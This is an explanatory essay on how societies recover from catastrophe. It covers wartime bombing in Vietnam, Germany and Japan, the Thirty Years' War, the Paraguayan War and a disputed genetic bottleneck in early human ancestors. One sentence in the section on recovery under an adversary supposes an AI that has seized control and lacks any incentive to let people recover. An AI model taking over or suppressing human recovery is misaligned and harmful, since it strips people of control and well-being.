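Japan and West Germany had industry and educated workers to rebuild with, while Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world. The US Air Force used about 6.2 million tons of munitions in Indochina between 1964 and 1973, almost three times the 2.15 million tons it had used in the Second World War. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft used another 1.5 million tons.

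In a "poverty trap", people who lose their tools and savings become too poor to replace them. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 Vietnamese districts. About 70% of the bombs fell on a tenth of the districts, many of them near the 17th parallel, which divided North from South Vietnam. Diplomats had chosen that line in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local farming or trade. Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from it to predict bombing, which reduced the risk of mistaking older differences between districts for effects of the war.

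Miguel and Roland's *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* found that bombing had no lasting effect through 2002 on poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. Consumption was moderately lower in heavily bombed districts in the early 1990s but then grew faster. Extra state investment in those districts after the war probably helped. The 2023 *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* corrected an error that had placed districts about two degrees too far north, but the main findings were largely unchanged.

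This comparison leaves out any harm the war did equally to all districts. In 2005 Vietnam's income per person was $3,256, while Thailand's was $8,666 and Malaysia's was $16,481. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, though the three countries differed in many other ways.

District averages can also hide damage to villages. *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Le Thy Ha, 2026) compares nearly identical villages in South Vietnam that were bombed to different degrees. American wartime planning relied on a rounded security score for each village, and villages just below a rounding threshold received more air strikes than those just above it. By 2018, an average level of bombing had raised the share of people in low-skilled work by about 10 percentage points and cut incomes by more than half, even among people born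 after the war. It had no detectable effect on population or schooling. The exact size of the income loss is doubtful, because poverty rose by only 5.6 percentage points. Even so, a village could regain its population and stay poorer than its neighbours.

Bombing had similar lasting effects in richer countries, and these would not show in a count of a city's inhabitants. Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that Tokyo's most heavily burned neighbourhoods still had slightly worse social and economic conditions decades later, and were less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association. The government had not set up a programme to compensate air-raid victims. People born in badly damaged West German towns had about 10% less wealth at the start of this century than people born elsewhere, and their children were poorer too. German children who lived through heavy destruction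 also got less schooling and grew up shorter.

Unexploded bombs can prolong the harm. Smith explains that bombs in Cambodia were less likely to go off in soft, fertile soil, which left some of the best farmland too dangerous to work. He also cites research on Laos that found lasting damage in the north but not in the south. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021), however, argues that the bombing hindered the whole country's growth.

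### National recovery in West Germany and Japan

A defeated country cannot draw on undamaged neighbours to recover as a bombed city can. Even so, the economist Angus Maddison estimates that German output per person fell by more than half between 1944 and 1946 but was above its 1939 level again by 1955. Japan's output per person also halved during the war's last year and passed its 1940 level in 1956. Returning to the old growth trend took longer, 15 to 20 years according to research on both world wars that Miguel and Roland cite.

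Germany and Japan had lost less equipment than their ruined cities suggest. German firms had invested so heavily during the war that western Germany had about a fifth more industrial plant in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing. Japan's targeted cities had lost two-thirds of their productive capacity, but a government survey found that the country as a whole had lost about a quarter of its physical wealth, leaving it with roughly as much as it had in 1935.

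Workers kept their skills as well. Some of Japan's wartime aircraft engineers later helped design its high-speed trains. West Germany gained millions of workers from the east, although many could not live where the jobs were. *The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó, 2012) found that the loss of urban housing left city factories short of labour, so machines that had survived the war stood partly idle until builders replaced the homes.

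Poor transport also held back production. In the winter of 1946–47 coal piled up at the Ruhr mines because the railways were damaged and the canals froze. Factories elsewhere closed for lack of fuel. Once railway workers had repaired enough locomotives and wagons, production rose again during 1947.

The Nazi government had also printed far more money than there were goods to buy, and price controls stayed in force after the war, so firms and farmers preferred to hoard or barter their goods. On 20 June 1948 the western Allies replaced the old currency with a much smaller quantity of Deutsche Marks, and the German economic director Ludwig Erhard lifted many price controls. Goods appeared in shops almost at once. Recorded industrial output in the American and British zones rose from about half its 1936 level in June to nearly four-fifths in December. The historian Werner Abelshauser argues that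 these figures exaggerate the reform's effect, because firms had been hiding part of their output and recovery was already under way in 1947.

Historians also disagree about how much the Marshall Plan contributed to the recovery. Under the plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion from 1948 to 1952. West Germany received about $1.4 billion, less than Britain or France. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), Alan Milward points out that output was rising before the aid arrived and argues that most of the region would have recovered without it.

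Marshall Plan aid was modest, at around 2.5% of the recipients' national income. If they had invested all of it, and each dollar had raised yearly output by 20 cents, the plan would have added half a percentage point to annual growth. By comparison, West Germany grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s. But averages may understate the value of dollars to countries that had almost none. If a mill is idle for lack of American cotton, a shipment of cotton can let it produce goods worth far more than the cotton itself. J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan* (1991), accept that the direct effect on investment was small and argue that the conditions attached to the aid mattered more, because they pushed governments towards stable money and freer markets.

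Japan also received about $2 billion in American aid, much of it food. Its wholesale prices rose roughly sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949, until the American banker Joseph Dodge imposed a balanced budget and a fixed exchange rate. These measures stopped the inflation but caused a slump. The Korean War ended the slump in 1950, when American forces began buying trucks, cloth and repairs from Japanese firms. Without that war Japan would probably have recovered more slowly.

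### Recovery under an adversary

Once the fighting stopped, the damage from bombing resembled the damage from a passive hazard. The fires went out, and radiation at the centre of Hiroshima fell to a thousandth of its initial level within a day and a millionth within a week. During the war, by contrast, bomber commanders photographed targets after each raid and sent crews back when repairs were under way.

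Recovery depended greatly on whether the attacker could keep striking. After the raid on Lübeck in March 1942, production was back to 90% of normal within a week. By mid-1944 the Allies could attack deep inside Germany repeatedly, and by watching for repairs and bombing again they came close to preventing recovery altogether. They bombed the Leuna synthetic fuel plant 22 times in the last year of the war, and although thousands of workers kept repairing it, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that it ran at an average of 9% of capacity. German output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September.

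After Germany surrendered, the Allies could hold back its economy without bombing. In 1945 the United States ordered its occupying army to do nothing to rebuild the economy beyond what would prevent disease and unrest. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed on a level-of-industry plan that limited German industry to about half of its 1938 output. The plan capped steel production at 5.8 million tons a year, roughly a quarter of the pre-war figure. It also banned the manufacture of aircraft, seagoing ships and synthetic fuel, and marked surplus factories for removal as reparations.

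The plan never fully tested whether a victor can hold down an industrial economy, because shortages of coal, food and transport kept German industry as a whole below the limit in 1946 and 1947. The threat of dismantling did discourage owners from investing, though. Soviet authorities removed perhaps a third of industrial capacity from their own zone, which is another reason for East Germany's slower start.

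The western Allies changed course mainly because a poor Germany was expensive for them. Germans in the crowded western zones could not grow enough food, and without exports they could not pay for imports, so American and British taxpayers paid to feed them. In 1946 Britain rationed bread at home, which it had not done during the war. France, the Netherlands and other neighbours needed German coal and machinery. After a visit in early 1947, the former American president Herbert Hoover reported that Germany could not become a farming country unless 25 million people died or left.

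Rivalry with the Soviet Union added a strategic reason to let German industry recover. American officials feared that hungry Germans and their neighbours would turn to communism, and they came to see West Germany as a possible ally. In August 1947 the Americans and British raised the steel limit for their zones to 10.7 million tons a year and allowed industry as a whole to return to about its 1936 level. The Allies continued to dismantle factories for several more years, on a shrinking scale. West German steelworks exceeded the remaining limit in 1950, when the Korean War had increased demand for their steel, and the Allies soon abandoned the limit. American officials also planned to remove factories from Japan, but dropped the idea as the cost of supporting the country grew.

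Germany therefore recovered under victors who could have stopped it, but only after they concluded that its recovery would help them. An AI in control might not have that incentive. The victors' division also mattered. If the four powers had agreed to keep Germany poor and been willing to pay for that, German skills and machines would have helped the country recover much less.

An occupier could redirect recovery even if it had no wish to prevent it. Takeda and Yamagishi describe how the US Army requisitioned Yokohama's old city centre and kept it for nearly ten years. Businesses could not wait that long, and the city's centre moved to another district with better transport.

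## Wars that killed a large share of the people: Germany after 1648 and Paraguay after 1870

The bombing of the 1940s destroyed far more homes than lives, but in two earlier wars the main loss was people. Germany's population fell by between 20% and 40% during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Paraguay probably lost at least 40% of its people between 1864 and 1870, when it fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Germany's population took about 80 years after the peace to recover, and Paraguay's took under 30. Wealth took longer to return to German cities, and Paraguay's population recovered under a different economic system than before the war.

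### How many people Germany lost

The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia against the Habsburg rulers of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred states, and drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France. Nobody counted the whole population before or after the war, so historians rely on partial lists of households, taxpayers or people who took communion. Each list leaves out an unknown share of the people, but if a district has similar lists from before and after the war, comparing them shows roughly how far its population fell.

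Günther Franz collected such comparisons from across Germany, and many later estimates build on them. Pfister and Fertig (2010), in *The Population History of Germany*, estimate that the population fell 41%, from 13.5 million in 1618 to 7.9 million in 1650. They extrapolated the 1618 figure from growth in the 1590s and call the 1650 figure a conjecture. Gierok (2023), in *The Thirty Years' War and the Decline of Urban Germany*, reports that most estimates of the loss are between 30% and 40%, and that the most cautious, by Peter Wilson, is 20%. Deaths are also hard to count because a family missing from a village tax list may have died or fled to the nearest walled town.

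After the Second World War, the historian Siegfried Steinberg played down all the economic effects of the Thirty Years' War. According to the Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", a German research centre on the peace of 1648, he offered no convincing evidence for this.

Disease killed far more people than fighting did, although no reliable national breakdown of the deaths exists. Pfister (2022) explains in *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850* that people on the move spread epidemics, especially plague, and that the war disrupted farming. Troops made food shortages worse by seizing supplies. Hunger also made infections deadlier, so it is hard to say how many deaths each cause accounted for.

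Losses varied greatly by region. German History in Documents and Images' *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years' War* (2025) maps Franz's estimates, which are highest in a band from Pomerania and Mecklenburg on the Baltic coast to the Palatinate and Württemberg in the south-west. Many districts there lost more than half their people, while much of the north-west lost few.

### Refilling the empty districts

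Lords in the emptiest districts needed tenants, and some rulers recruited them abroad. In the Palatinate, the Elector Karl Ludwig offered settlers tax relief and tolerated Mennonites, a Protestant group that many other states persecuted. In 1685 the Elector of Brandenburg invited Huguenots, Protestants fleeing France, and about 20,000 came. In *Germanna History Notes*, the family historian John Blankenbaker also describes migration into the south-west and says that families there had more children because land was plentiful.

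Migration could repopulate a district but did much less for the national total. A peasant who moved from Westphalia to the Palatinate helped the Palatinate recover relative to other regions but did not add to Germany's population. Germany took in around 40,000 Huguenots, or about 0.5% of its population in 1650. By 1700 the population had grown by more than 3 million, so most of the growth must have come from births exceeding deaths.

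### The regrowth formula and the German record

Germany's population grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% a year in both the sixteenth and the eighteenth centuries, according to Pfister. The regrowth formula shows how long recovery would have taken at that ordinary pace. The old population divided by the new one is 13.5/7.9, or about 1.71, and its natural logarithm is 0.536. At 0.45% a year,

t = 0.536 / 0.0045 ≈ 119 years

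Germany should therefore have regained its 1618 population around 1770, but it seems to have done so about 40 years earlier. Pfister and Fertig estimate that it had between 11.1 and 11.7 million people in 1700 and between 14.3 and 14.6 million in 1740. With steady growth between those dates, the population would have passed 13.5 million around 1730. This implies average growth of about 0.67% a year since 1650, one and a half times the normal rate.

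Plentiful land could explain the faster growth. Plague also returned less often than in the century after the Black Death, when Europe's population took far longer to recover from a similar loss.

But the calculation depends heavily on the conjectured population for 1650. If Wilson's estimate of a 20% loss is right, Germany still had 10.8 million people that year and needed to grow only 0.33% a year to reach 14.6 million by 1740. It would then have regained its prewar population around 1717. This changes the recovery date by little more than a decade, but it removes the evidence that growth was unusually fast.

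### Why German cities stayed poorer

Germany's survivors gained less from the fall in population than Malthus's theory would predict. Output per person had dropped during the sixteenth century as the population grew. It rose after the war, but Gierok notes that it did not regain its pre-war level until well into the eighteenth century.

One reason is that armies had taken so much of the towns' wealth. The imperial commander Albrecht von Wallenstein made local communities pay for the troops stationed among them, and extracted at least 440,000 guilders from Nuremberg. Munich paid the Swedish army 300,000 thalers in 1632 not to sack the city. Gierok estimates from the records of 17 towns that urban wealth fell by 34% on average. More than half of what the towns spent on the war came from wealth taxes and borrowing, which left the survivors with debts as well as smaller savings.

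These armies were adversaries, and a town that regained some wealth had more for them to take. But the armies depended on local officials to raise money and find lodgings, so commanders generally preferred regular payments to plunder.

Gierok argues that these payments explain a substantial part of the cities' decline. The shift of trade towards the Atlantic also hurt the southern cities, though it helped Hamburg, and guilds contributed to the decline by using their privileges to limit competition. The share of Germans living in towns did not return to its 1500 level until about 1760, but it had already fallen by 1560, so the war cannot explain the whole delay.

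### The dispute over Paraguay's losses

Modern historians' estimates of Paraguay's population loss range from 8.7% to 69%, and one writer in 1871 put it at 87%. The modern estimates vary so widely because historians disagree about both how many people lived there in 1864 and how many were left in 1870.

In Paraguay's last pre-war census, in 1846, parish priests counted about 239,000 people. Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, found that the records of at least eleven parishes were missing, along with those of most Indians in the former Jesuit missions. They raised the total to 284,000–293,000 and allowed for growth of roughly 2% a year, which gave 420,000–450,000 people by 1864. An older claim that Paraguay had 1.3 million people in 1861 implies that the population grew about fivefold in 15 years.

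Reber (2002), in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, defends a much lower figure. Reber multiplied the number of households in lists from 1864 by an estimated 5.5 to 7 people per household, which originally gave a population of 286,000 to 318,000. Reber later allowed for as many as 370,000.

In the 1990s, Major Hugo Mendoza came across a forgotten post-war census from 1870 in the archive of Paraguay's defence ministry. Its figures, plus those for two towns from other sources, add up to 116,351 people. Whigham and Potthast added 25,000 to 50,000 for places with no census returns and concluded that the country had lost 60% to 69% of its people.

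Reber objects that more than half of Paraguay's 95 districts are missing, including remote ones where refugees may have gone. Whigham and Potthast (2002) reply in *Refining the Numbers* that even in the 1880s three-quarters of Paraguayans lived in the small area between Asunción and Villarrica, and that they have figures for most of that area. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, prefers a total of 221,079, which a German consul reported from a census of January 1873. Whigham and Potthast found no mention of that census in Paraguayan newspapers of the time.

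Later censuses can be used to test estimates of Paraguay's post-war population. The census of 1899–1900 counted 490,719 people. Few immigrants had come, so each estimate implies how far births must have exceeded deaths to reach that number. *Revisão, e algumas contribuições, ao debate da demografia paraguaia da segunda metade do século XIX* (Prado, 2022) reviews all the later censuses and puts the loss at about 42%.

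| Estimate | Population in 1864 | Population after the war | Loss | Yearly growth needed to reach the 1900 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whigham and Potthast | 420,000–450,000 | 141,000–166,000 | 60–69% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Kleinpenning | 389,000–457,000 | 221,000–230,000 | 43–52% | 2.8–3.0% |
| Prado | About 450,000 | About 261,000 | About 42% | 2.1% |
| Reber | 286,000–318,000 | 261,000–293,000 | 8.7% to about 18% | 1.7–2.1% |

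Reber compiled nineteenth-century growth rates from across the Americas, and the highest was about 2.7%. Whigham and Potthast's figures require much faster growth than that for thirty years. Whigham and Potthast reply that the post-war birth rate must have been abnormally high, because women were so numerous and many men had children with several of them. Their census gives this argument some support. Women aged roughly 12 to 50 made up 38% of the people whose age and sex it records, compared with about a quarter in a balanced population. But about half of the children born after the war were boys, so this effect would have faded as they grew up and could hardly have sustained such rapid growth until 1900.

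Whigham and Potthast also distrust the 1886 census, because the official in charge later raised its total by 37%, from 239,774 to 329,645. Paraguay was then trying to attract foreign investors, which gave it a motive to exaggerate its workforce. But if the original total were right, the population would have had to grow by more than 5% a year until 1899, so a large correction was probably justified.

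Reber's low estimate of 286,000 people has a different problem. Prado cites evidence that the Paraguayan army had 70,000 to 80,000 men aged 16 to 45 in its camps in 1864, but a country of that size would probably have had only about 60,000 men of that age in total.

A loss of 40% to 50% fits this evidence best. This estimate is uncertain because Prado's post-war figure of 261,000 comes from Reber, who worked backwards from the 1899 census by assuming growth of about 2% a year. If Paraguay had between 420,000 and 450,000 people in 1864, and the revised total for 1886 is roughly right, it regained its pre-war population in the mid to late 1890s.

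### The shortage of men

The rival counts agree much more closely on the shortage of men. The 1870 census recorded about four women for every man aged roughly 12 to 50. Kleinpenning's preferred count had 3.7 women for every man aged 15 or over. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, had conscripted men aged 17 to 40 before the war and called up all males in 1867. By 1869 boys as young as ten were in the army. Cholera, measles and hunger killed civilians as well as soldiers.

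Paraguay's ratio of women to men fell to about 1.4 by 1886 and 1.16 by 1899, but only because new generations had roughly equal numbers of men and women and the older one was dying out. In 1886 there were still about 3.5 women for every man among people old enough to have fought.

In *Country of Women?* (2022), Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues used 134,000 baptism records to study how the shortage of men affected families. Before the war, babies in Paraguay were 7 percentage points more likely to be born outside marriage than babies in nearby parts of Argentina. The gap grew to 22 points in the 1870s and had returned to about its old size by the 1880s. Births outside marriage had been common in Paraguay long before the war, partly because of the customs of the indigenous Guaraní.

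Other effects may have lasted much longer. In censuses from 1972 to 2002, women headed about 20% of Paraguayan households. The share was 2.8 percentage points higher within 30 kilometres of the routes the armies took during the war than farther away. Women near the routes were also more likely to have a job and to have finished primary school. But these places may have differed for other reasons, because the armies did not choose their routes at random and men near the routes also had more schooling. Paraguayan women as a whole were less likely to have jobs than women just across the border.

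*Long-Term Effects of the Paraguayan War* (Boggiano, 2020) reports that more than 130 years after the war, partner violence was still 5.5% more likely than average in the municipalities the war had affected most.

### Paraguay's economy and institutions

Before the war, the Paraguayan state ran much of the economy. Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, describes centrally administered farms, large cattle herds, and inefficient shipbuilding and textile industries. The government had also hired British engineers to build a railway.

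The victors set up a provisional government in Asunción and took disputed territory. Brazilian troops stayed until 1876. Paraguay survived as a state partly because Brazil and Argentina each preferred an independent Paraguay to one that the other controlled. Like West Germany after 1945, it benefited from a rivalry between its conquerors.

The new government had few people to tax. *Economic policy in times of scarcity*, a study of Paraguay in the 1870s, describes a vicious circle in which the state constantly needed emergency measures to stay solvent, and these often soon backfired. In the 1880s the government sold thousands of square leagues of public land to speculators for very little. Whigham and Potthast suggest it had little choice, since there were too few Paraguayans to work even the private farms. By the time the population had recovered, private companies owned much of the land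 the state had controlled before the war.

It is harder to tell whether the war permanently lowered Paraguay's position relative to its neighbours. *The Case of Paraguay*, a monetary and fiscal history, finds that output per person grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 1960 and 2017, close to the Latin American average. Growth at that rate would not have closed a large gap with richer countries, but the figure doesn't show when the gap opened. Paraguay was already landlocked, isolated and short of people before 1864, and it fought another major war, against Bolivia, in the 1930s.

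## The disputed population bottleneck about 900,000 years ago

Some geneticists think that human ancestors once came much closer to extinction than people have in any plague or war in recorded history. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, estimated that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals from around 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. This was long before our species existed, and long before the bottleneck that some researchers link to the eruption of Toba in Sumatra. The main evidence is a statistical pattern in the DNA of living people. Other geneticists have since shown that a much milder decline could produce almost the same pattern, and most tests published since 2023 count against a severe bottleneck.

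### How DNA reveals past population size

A population bottleneck is a period when a population is very small, which reduces the genetic variety of its descendants. Geneticists measure its severity by effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same genetic variety, where everyone mates at random and has the same chance of leaving children. In real populations some people have many children and others have none, so the effective size is usually much smaller than the number of people alive. More than eight billion people are alive today, but geneticists often put humanity's long-run effective size at about 10,000, because our ancestors were few for most of the past.

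Larger populations tend to have more genetic variety because their copies of the same stretch of DNA tend to have older shared ancestors. Each person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent, so a population of N people has 2N copies. If we pick two copies of the same stretch of DNA, the chance that both came from a single copy in the previous generation is 1/(2N). Their shared ancestor therefore lived 2N generations ago on average. At 24 years to a generation, that is 480,000 years for an effective size of 10,000, but about 61,000 years for an effective size of 1,280. Mutations build up in both copies after they separate, so copies with an older shared ancestor differ more.

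FitCoal, the method behind the 2023 estimate, uses the site frequency spectrum, which counts how many variants appear once, twice and so on in a sample of genome copies. In a sample of four copies, a mutation can appear in one, two or three of them. (If it appears in all four, the sample does not vary at that point.) If the population has always been the same size, the expected counts are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. For example, 600 variants might appear once, 300 twice and 200 three times.

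The ratio comes from the ancestry of the four copies. Going back in time, their lines of descent merge in shared ancestors, from four lines to three, then two, and finally one. A mutation in any line passes to all the sampled copies that descend from it. The number of variants found in one, two or three copies is therefore proportional to the total length of the lines that lead to that many copies. The table gives average lengths in units of 2N generations.

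| Stage | Length of stage | Lines leading to one copy | Lines leading to two | Lines leading to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three lines | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two lines | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

If an ancient bottleneck made the last two lines merge sooner and halved the average length of the two-line stage, the totals would become 1.67, 0.67 and 0.33. For every 600 variants that appear once, only 240 would appear twice and 120 three times. The bottleneck would leave this shortage of more common variants as a trace.

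But the counts show only the average length of each stage. A short, severe bottleneck and a long, mild one can shorten the two-line stage by the same amount, and the four copies would then give the same spectrum. A larger sample adds more stages, but most of them are recent, because some lines merge quickly when there are many. Terhorst and Song (2015), in *Fundamental limits on the accuracy of demographic inference*, proved that sampling more people cannot overcome the limit a bottleneck places on inferring older events.

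More variable sites in the DNA help, but very slowly. In the cases that Terhorst and Song studied, the lower limit on the error shrinks with the logarithm of the number of sites, so going from one million sites to a hundred million lowers it by only a quarter. In many statistical problems, the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundredfold increase would cut it by nine-tenths.

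### The FitCoal estimate

FitCoal calculates the spectrum that a proposed history of population sizes should produce, and searches for the history whose spectrum best matches the observed one. Hu and colleagues applied it to the genomes of 3,154 living people. According to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, they found the bottleneck directly in all ten African populations they examined but only a weak signal of it in the 40 non-African ones.

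*Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?* (Taub, 2024) gives the fall in population as 98.7%, which implies an effective size of about 98,000 beforehand. A fall that large could have happened without a single disaster. If deaths had exceeded births by 0.43% a year, it would have taken a thousand years. The number of people alive would also have been higher than the effective size of 1,280, because children, old people and adults who left no descendants would add to the total.

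A bottleneck this long would have left a strong mark on our ancestors' DNA. At 24 years to a generation, 117,000 years is about 4,900 generations. The chance that two lines of descent pass through it without merging is

e^(−4,875/2,560) ≈ 0.15

so about 85% of the pairs still separate when they reached the bottleneck, going back in time, would have merged inside it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Early Ancestral Bottleneck Could've Spelled the End for Modern Humans* (2023) puts the loss at about 66% of current genetic diversity, and suggests that ice ages, drought and the disappearance of prey caused the decline.

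*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) had already suggested a fall in numbers around that time. It examined what share of DNA stretches had a common ancestor more than two million years ago. Almost none would be that old if the effective population size had always been 10,000, and almost all would be if it had always been 100,000. The actual share was 19%, which would fit a drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. However, the researchers assumed a sudden drop between those two sizes and estimated only its date. Their result is also compatible with a population that fell to 10,000 and stayed there, without ever approaching 1,280.

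### A sharp bottleneck from a mild decline

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether FitCoal could produce a bottleneck that had never happened. They took the spectrum that Hu and colleagues' history predicts and used another program, mushi, to look for a history that would give nearly the same spectrum without any sudden, large change in population size. They found one with only a mild decline.

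They then simulated 216 genome copies under this milder history, to mimic the Yoruba sample from Nigeria that Hu and colleagues had analysed, and tried to reconstruct the history with three programs. Relate and MSMC2 got it roughly right, but FitCoal produced a sharp, severe bottleneck. Deng and colleagues gave FitCoal the expected spectrum instead of counts from the simulated genomes, so random noise cannot have caused the error.

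MSMC2 had an advantage because it uses information that the spectrum discards. *Not Just Ne Ne-More* (2025) explains that it compares genome copies in pairs. Long stretches with few differences point to a recent shared ancestor, and stretches with many differences to an older one. Aylwyn Scally, a geneticist at Cambridge, told Taub that if only one method detects a signal, its inventors need to explain why the others miss it, and that Hu and colleagues had not done so. Scally also thinks that genetic differences between living people reveal very little about anything before about 200,000 years ago. That is a reason to doubt FitCoal's bottleneck, but it also makes the other methods' failure to find one less conclusive.

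Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the history with a bottleneck fitted the data worse than the one without. This is a more serious problem for Hu and colleagues than Deng's result. If the two histories fitted equally well, the bottleneck might still be real, and researchers would need other evidence to decide. The worse fit means that the spectrum gives no reason to believe in the bottleneck.

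Hu and colleagues also gave no measure of statistical uncertainty for the bottleneck. Jonathan Terhorst has since developed PHLASH, a method that JTH Lab's *Phlash Paper In Nature Genetics* (2025) describes as fast enough to estimate uncertainty from whole genomes. PHLASH combines the spectrum with the ages of shared ancestors and how often people inherit neighbouring variants together. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, reports that PHLASH gave little support to a dramatic ancient bottleneck. Gutenkunst also cites 2026 simulations in which FitCoal performed well overall but could produce false ancient bottlenecks.

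The bottleneck's signal is also puzzlingly weak in non-African populations. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and even the most distantly related African groups separated less than 400,000 years ago. They therefore all had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago, and Deng and colleagues argue that a bottleneck at that date could not have affected Africans alone. But non-Africans descend from a small group that left Africa, and that later bottleneck could have kept FitCoal from detecting an older one. The weak signal outside Africa is suspicious, but it does not rule out the earlier bottleneck.

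### One population or several

FitCoal models our ancestors as a single population in which anyone could mate with anyone else. If they lived in separate groups, the results could be misleading. Traced back in time, two lines of descent in different groups can merge only before the groups separated, so their shared ancestor is old, as it would be in a large population. Two lines in the same small group merge quickly. When groups split or join, the rate of merging changes, and a method that assumes one population will infer a change in population size even if the total number of people stayed the same.

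Our ancestors probably did live in separate groups for much of the period. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) analysed one genome from each of 26 present-day populations. A model with two ancestral populations fit the data much better than a model with one. In their reconstruction, the two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and joined again about 290,000 years ago. They estimate that 79% of living people's ancestry comes from one population and 21% from the other.

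This reconstruction also includes a severe bottleneck. The University of Cambridge reports that one of the two populations shrank to a very small size immediately after they separated, then grew slowly for a million years. If that is right, there was a crash, but it happened hundreds of thousands of years before the one Hu and colleagues proposed, and another population of our ancestors escaped it. Scally's warning that modern DNA reveals little about such distant times applies to this reconstruction too.

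### The original team's reply

In July 2026 the FitCoal team answered its critics in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which averaged ten billion simulations to get a benchmark for the expected spectrum. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) gives the results. A sample of 216 genome copies has 215 categories of variant, from those that appear once to those that appear 215 times. FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of them and was within one generation in the rest. Mushi's estimates were off by a factor of about 100. FitCoal also took about 0.00013 seconds for a calculation that took mushi 1.29 seconds.

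The team then simulated genomes from a population that had been through the severe bottleneck. FitCoal recovered the bottleneck and mushi did not.

These results are a good answer to doubts based on mushi's failure to find the bottleneck. Mushi favours smooth histories, so that failure is weak evidence against a sharp event. But Deng and colleagues had asked whether FitCoal finds bottlenecks that never happened. Simulations that contain a real bottleneck cannot answer that, because they only test whether a method detects a bottleneck that is there.

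The accuracy check is more relevant to Deng's experiment. If mushi calculated the spectrum that Deng and colleagues analysed with FitCoal, small errors in it might have distorted FitCoal's result. The mild decline would then match Hu and colleagues' spectrum less well than it appeared to. But real data also contain small errors, from sequencing and from mistakes about which version of a variant is older. If errors of that size can make FitCoal infer near-extinction from a mild decline, its result from real genomes is also in doubt.

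Greater accuracy does not settle the dispute with Cousins and Durvasula either. Mushi's errors could have distorted their comparison, but testing this requires recalculating the fit of both histories with the same accurate method and seeing which matches the real data better. A better fit for the bottleneck history would be much stronger evidence for the bottleneck than FitCoal's speed.

Zhou and colleagues do better on the African puzzle. They find no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African populations, as we would expect if all these populations had the same ancestors at the time. Gutenkunst reports that the team also tested one specific arrangement of separate ancestral groups and argued that it would not produce a false bottleneck. Many other arrangements are possible, so FitCoal's assumption of a single population remains a serious weakness. The lack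 of support from PHLASH, which does not depend on mushi, also remains a serious weakness.

A severe bottleneck is still possible, but the genetic evidence does not establish one, because a milder decline or a change in how separate groups mixed could explain the same data.

### Fossils and climate

Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence outside genetics. Few human fossils from Africa date from around the time of the bottleneck, when cold periods were becoming longer and more intense. But *Pan-Africanism vs. single-origin of Homo sapiens* (2022) describes the African fossil record as poor from 900,000 to 600,000 years ago, and Hu and colleagues' bottleneck ended 813,000 years ago. If a shortage of people caused the shortage of fossils, fossils should become more common once the population recovered. The shortage may instead mean that few bones survived or that few people have looked in the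 right places.

Humans were living in many other places at the time. *Magnetostratigraphic dating of the hominin occupation of Bailong Cave, central China* (2018) finds that early humans flourished and spread in East Asia during the same change in climate. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the anthropologist Chris Stringer, quoted in Popular Archaeology, conclude that whatever caused the bottleneck had limited or short-lived effects on other human lineages. This makes a worldwide climate disaster unlikely but does not rule out a local one, because the humans in East Asia may have contributed little or nothing to our ancestry.

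The team's other evidence is weaker. Chimpanzees and gorillas have 48 chromosomes and we have 46, because two ancestral chromosomes fused into our chromosome 2. Such a change can spread by chance more easily in a small population, but it does not require one as small as 1,280, and its date is uncertain. Brain size increased later, which fits many population histories.

Better-dated sites could help settle the question. Stringer argues in Ashworth's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that a severe bottleneck becomes less likely with every site that researchers can firmly date to the period. It would become more likely if they found many sites from before and after the period but none from within it. DNA from Neanderthals and their extinct relatives, the Denisovans, could also help. If both groups separated from our ancestors after 813,000 years ago, their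 genomes should show traces of the same bottleneck.

### What such a long survival would show

If the bottleneck was real, a very small population survived for far longer than *Homo sapiens* has had farms, towns or writing. In a news report that Portside reprinted, Stringer called it remarkable that our ancestors got through at all. Nautilus' *We got lucky as a species* (2026) puts the minimum population needed for survival at between 500 and 5,000, a range that includes the bottleneck's estimated effective size of 1,280. However, the living population could have been several times its effective size, so the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Only populations that survived have living descendants to sample, so one survival would not show that a group of that size would usually last.

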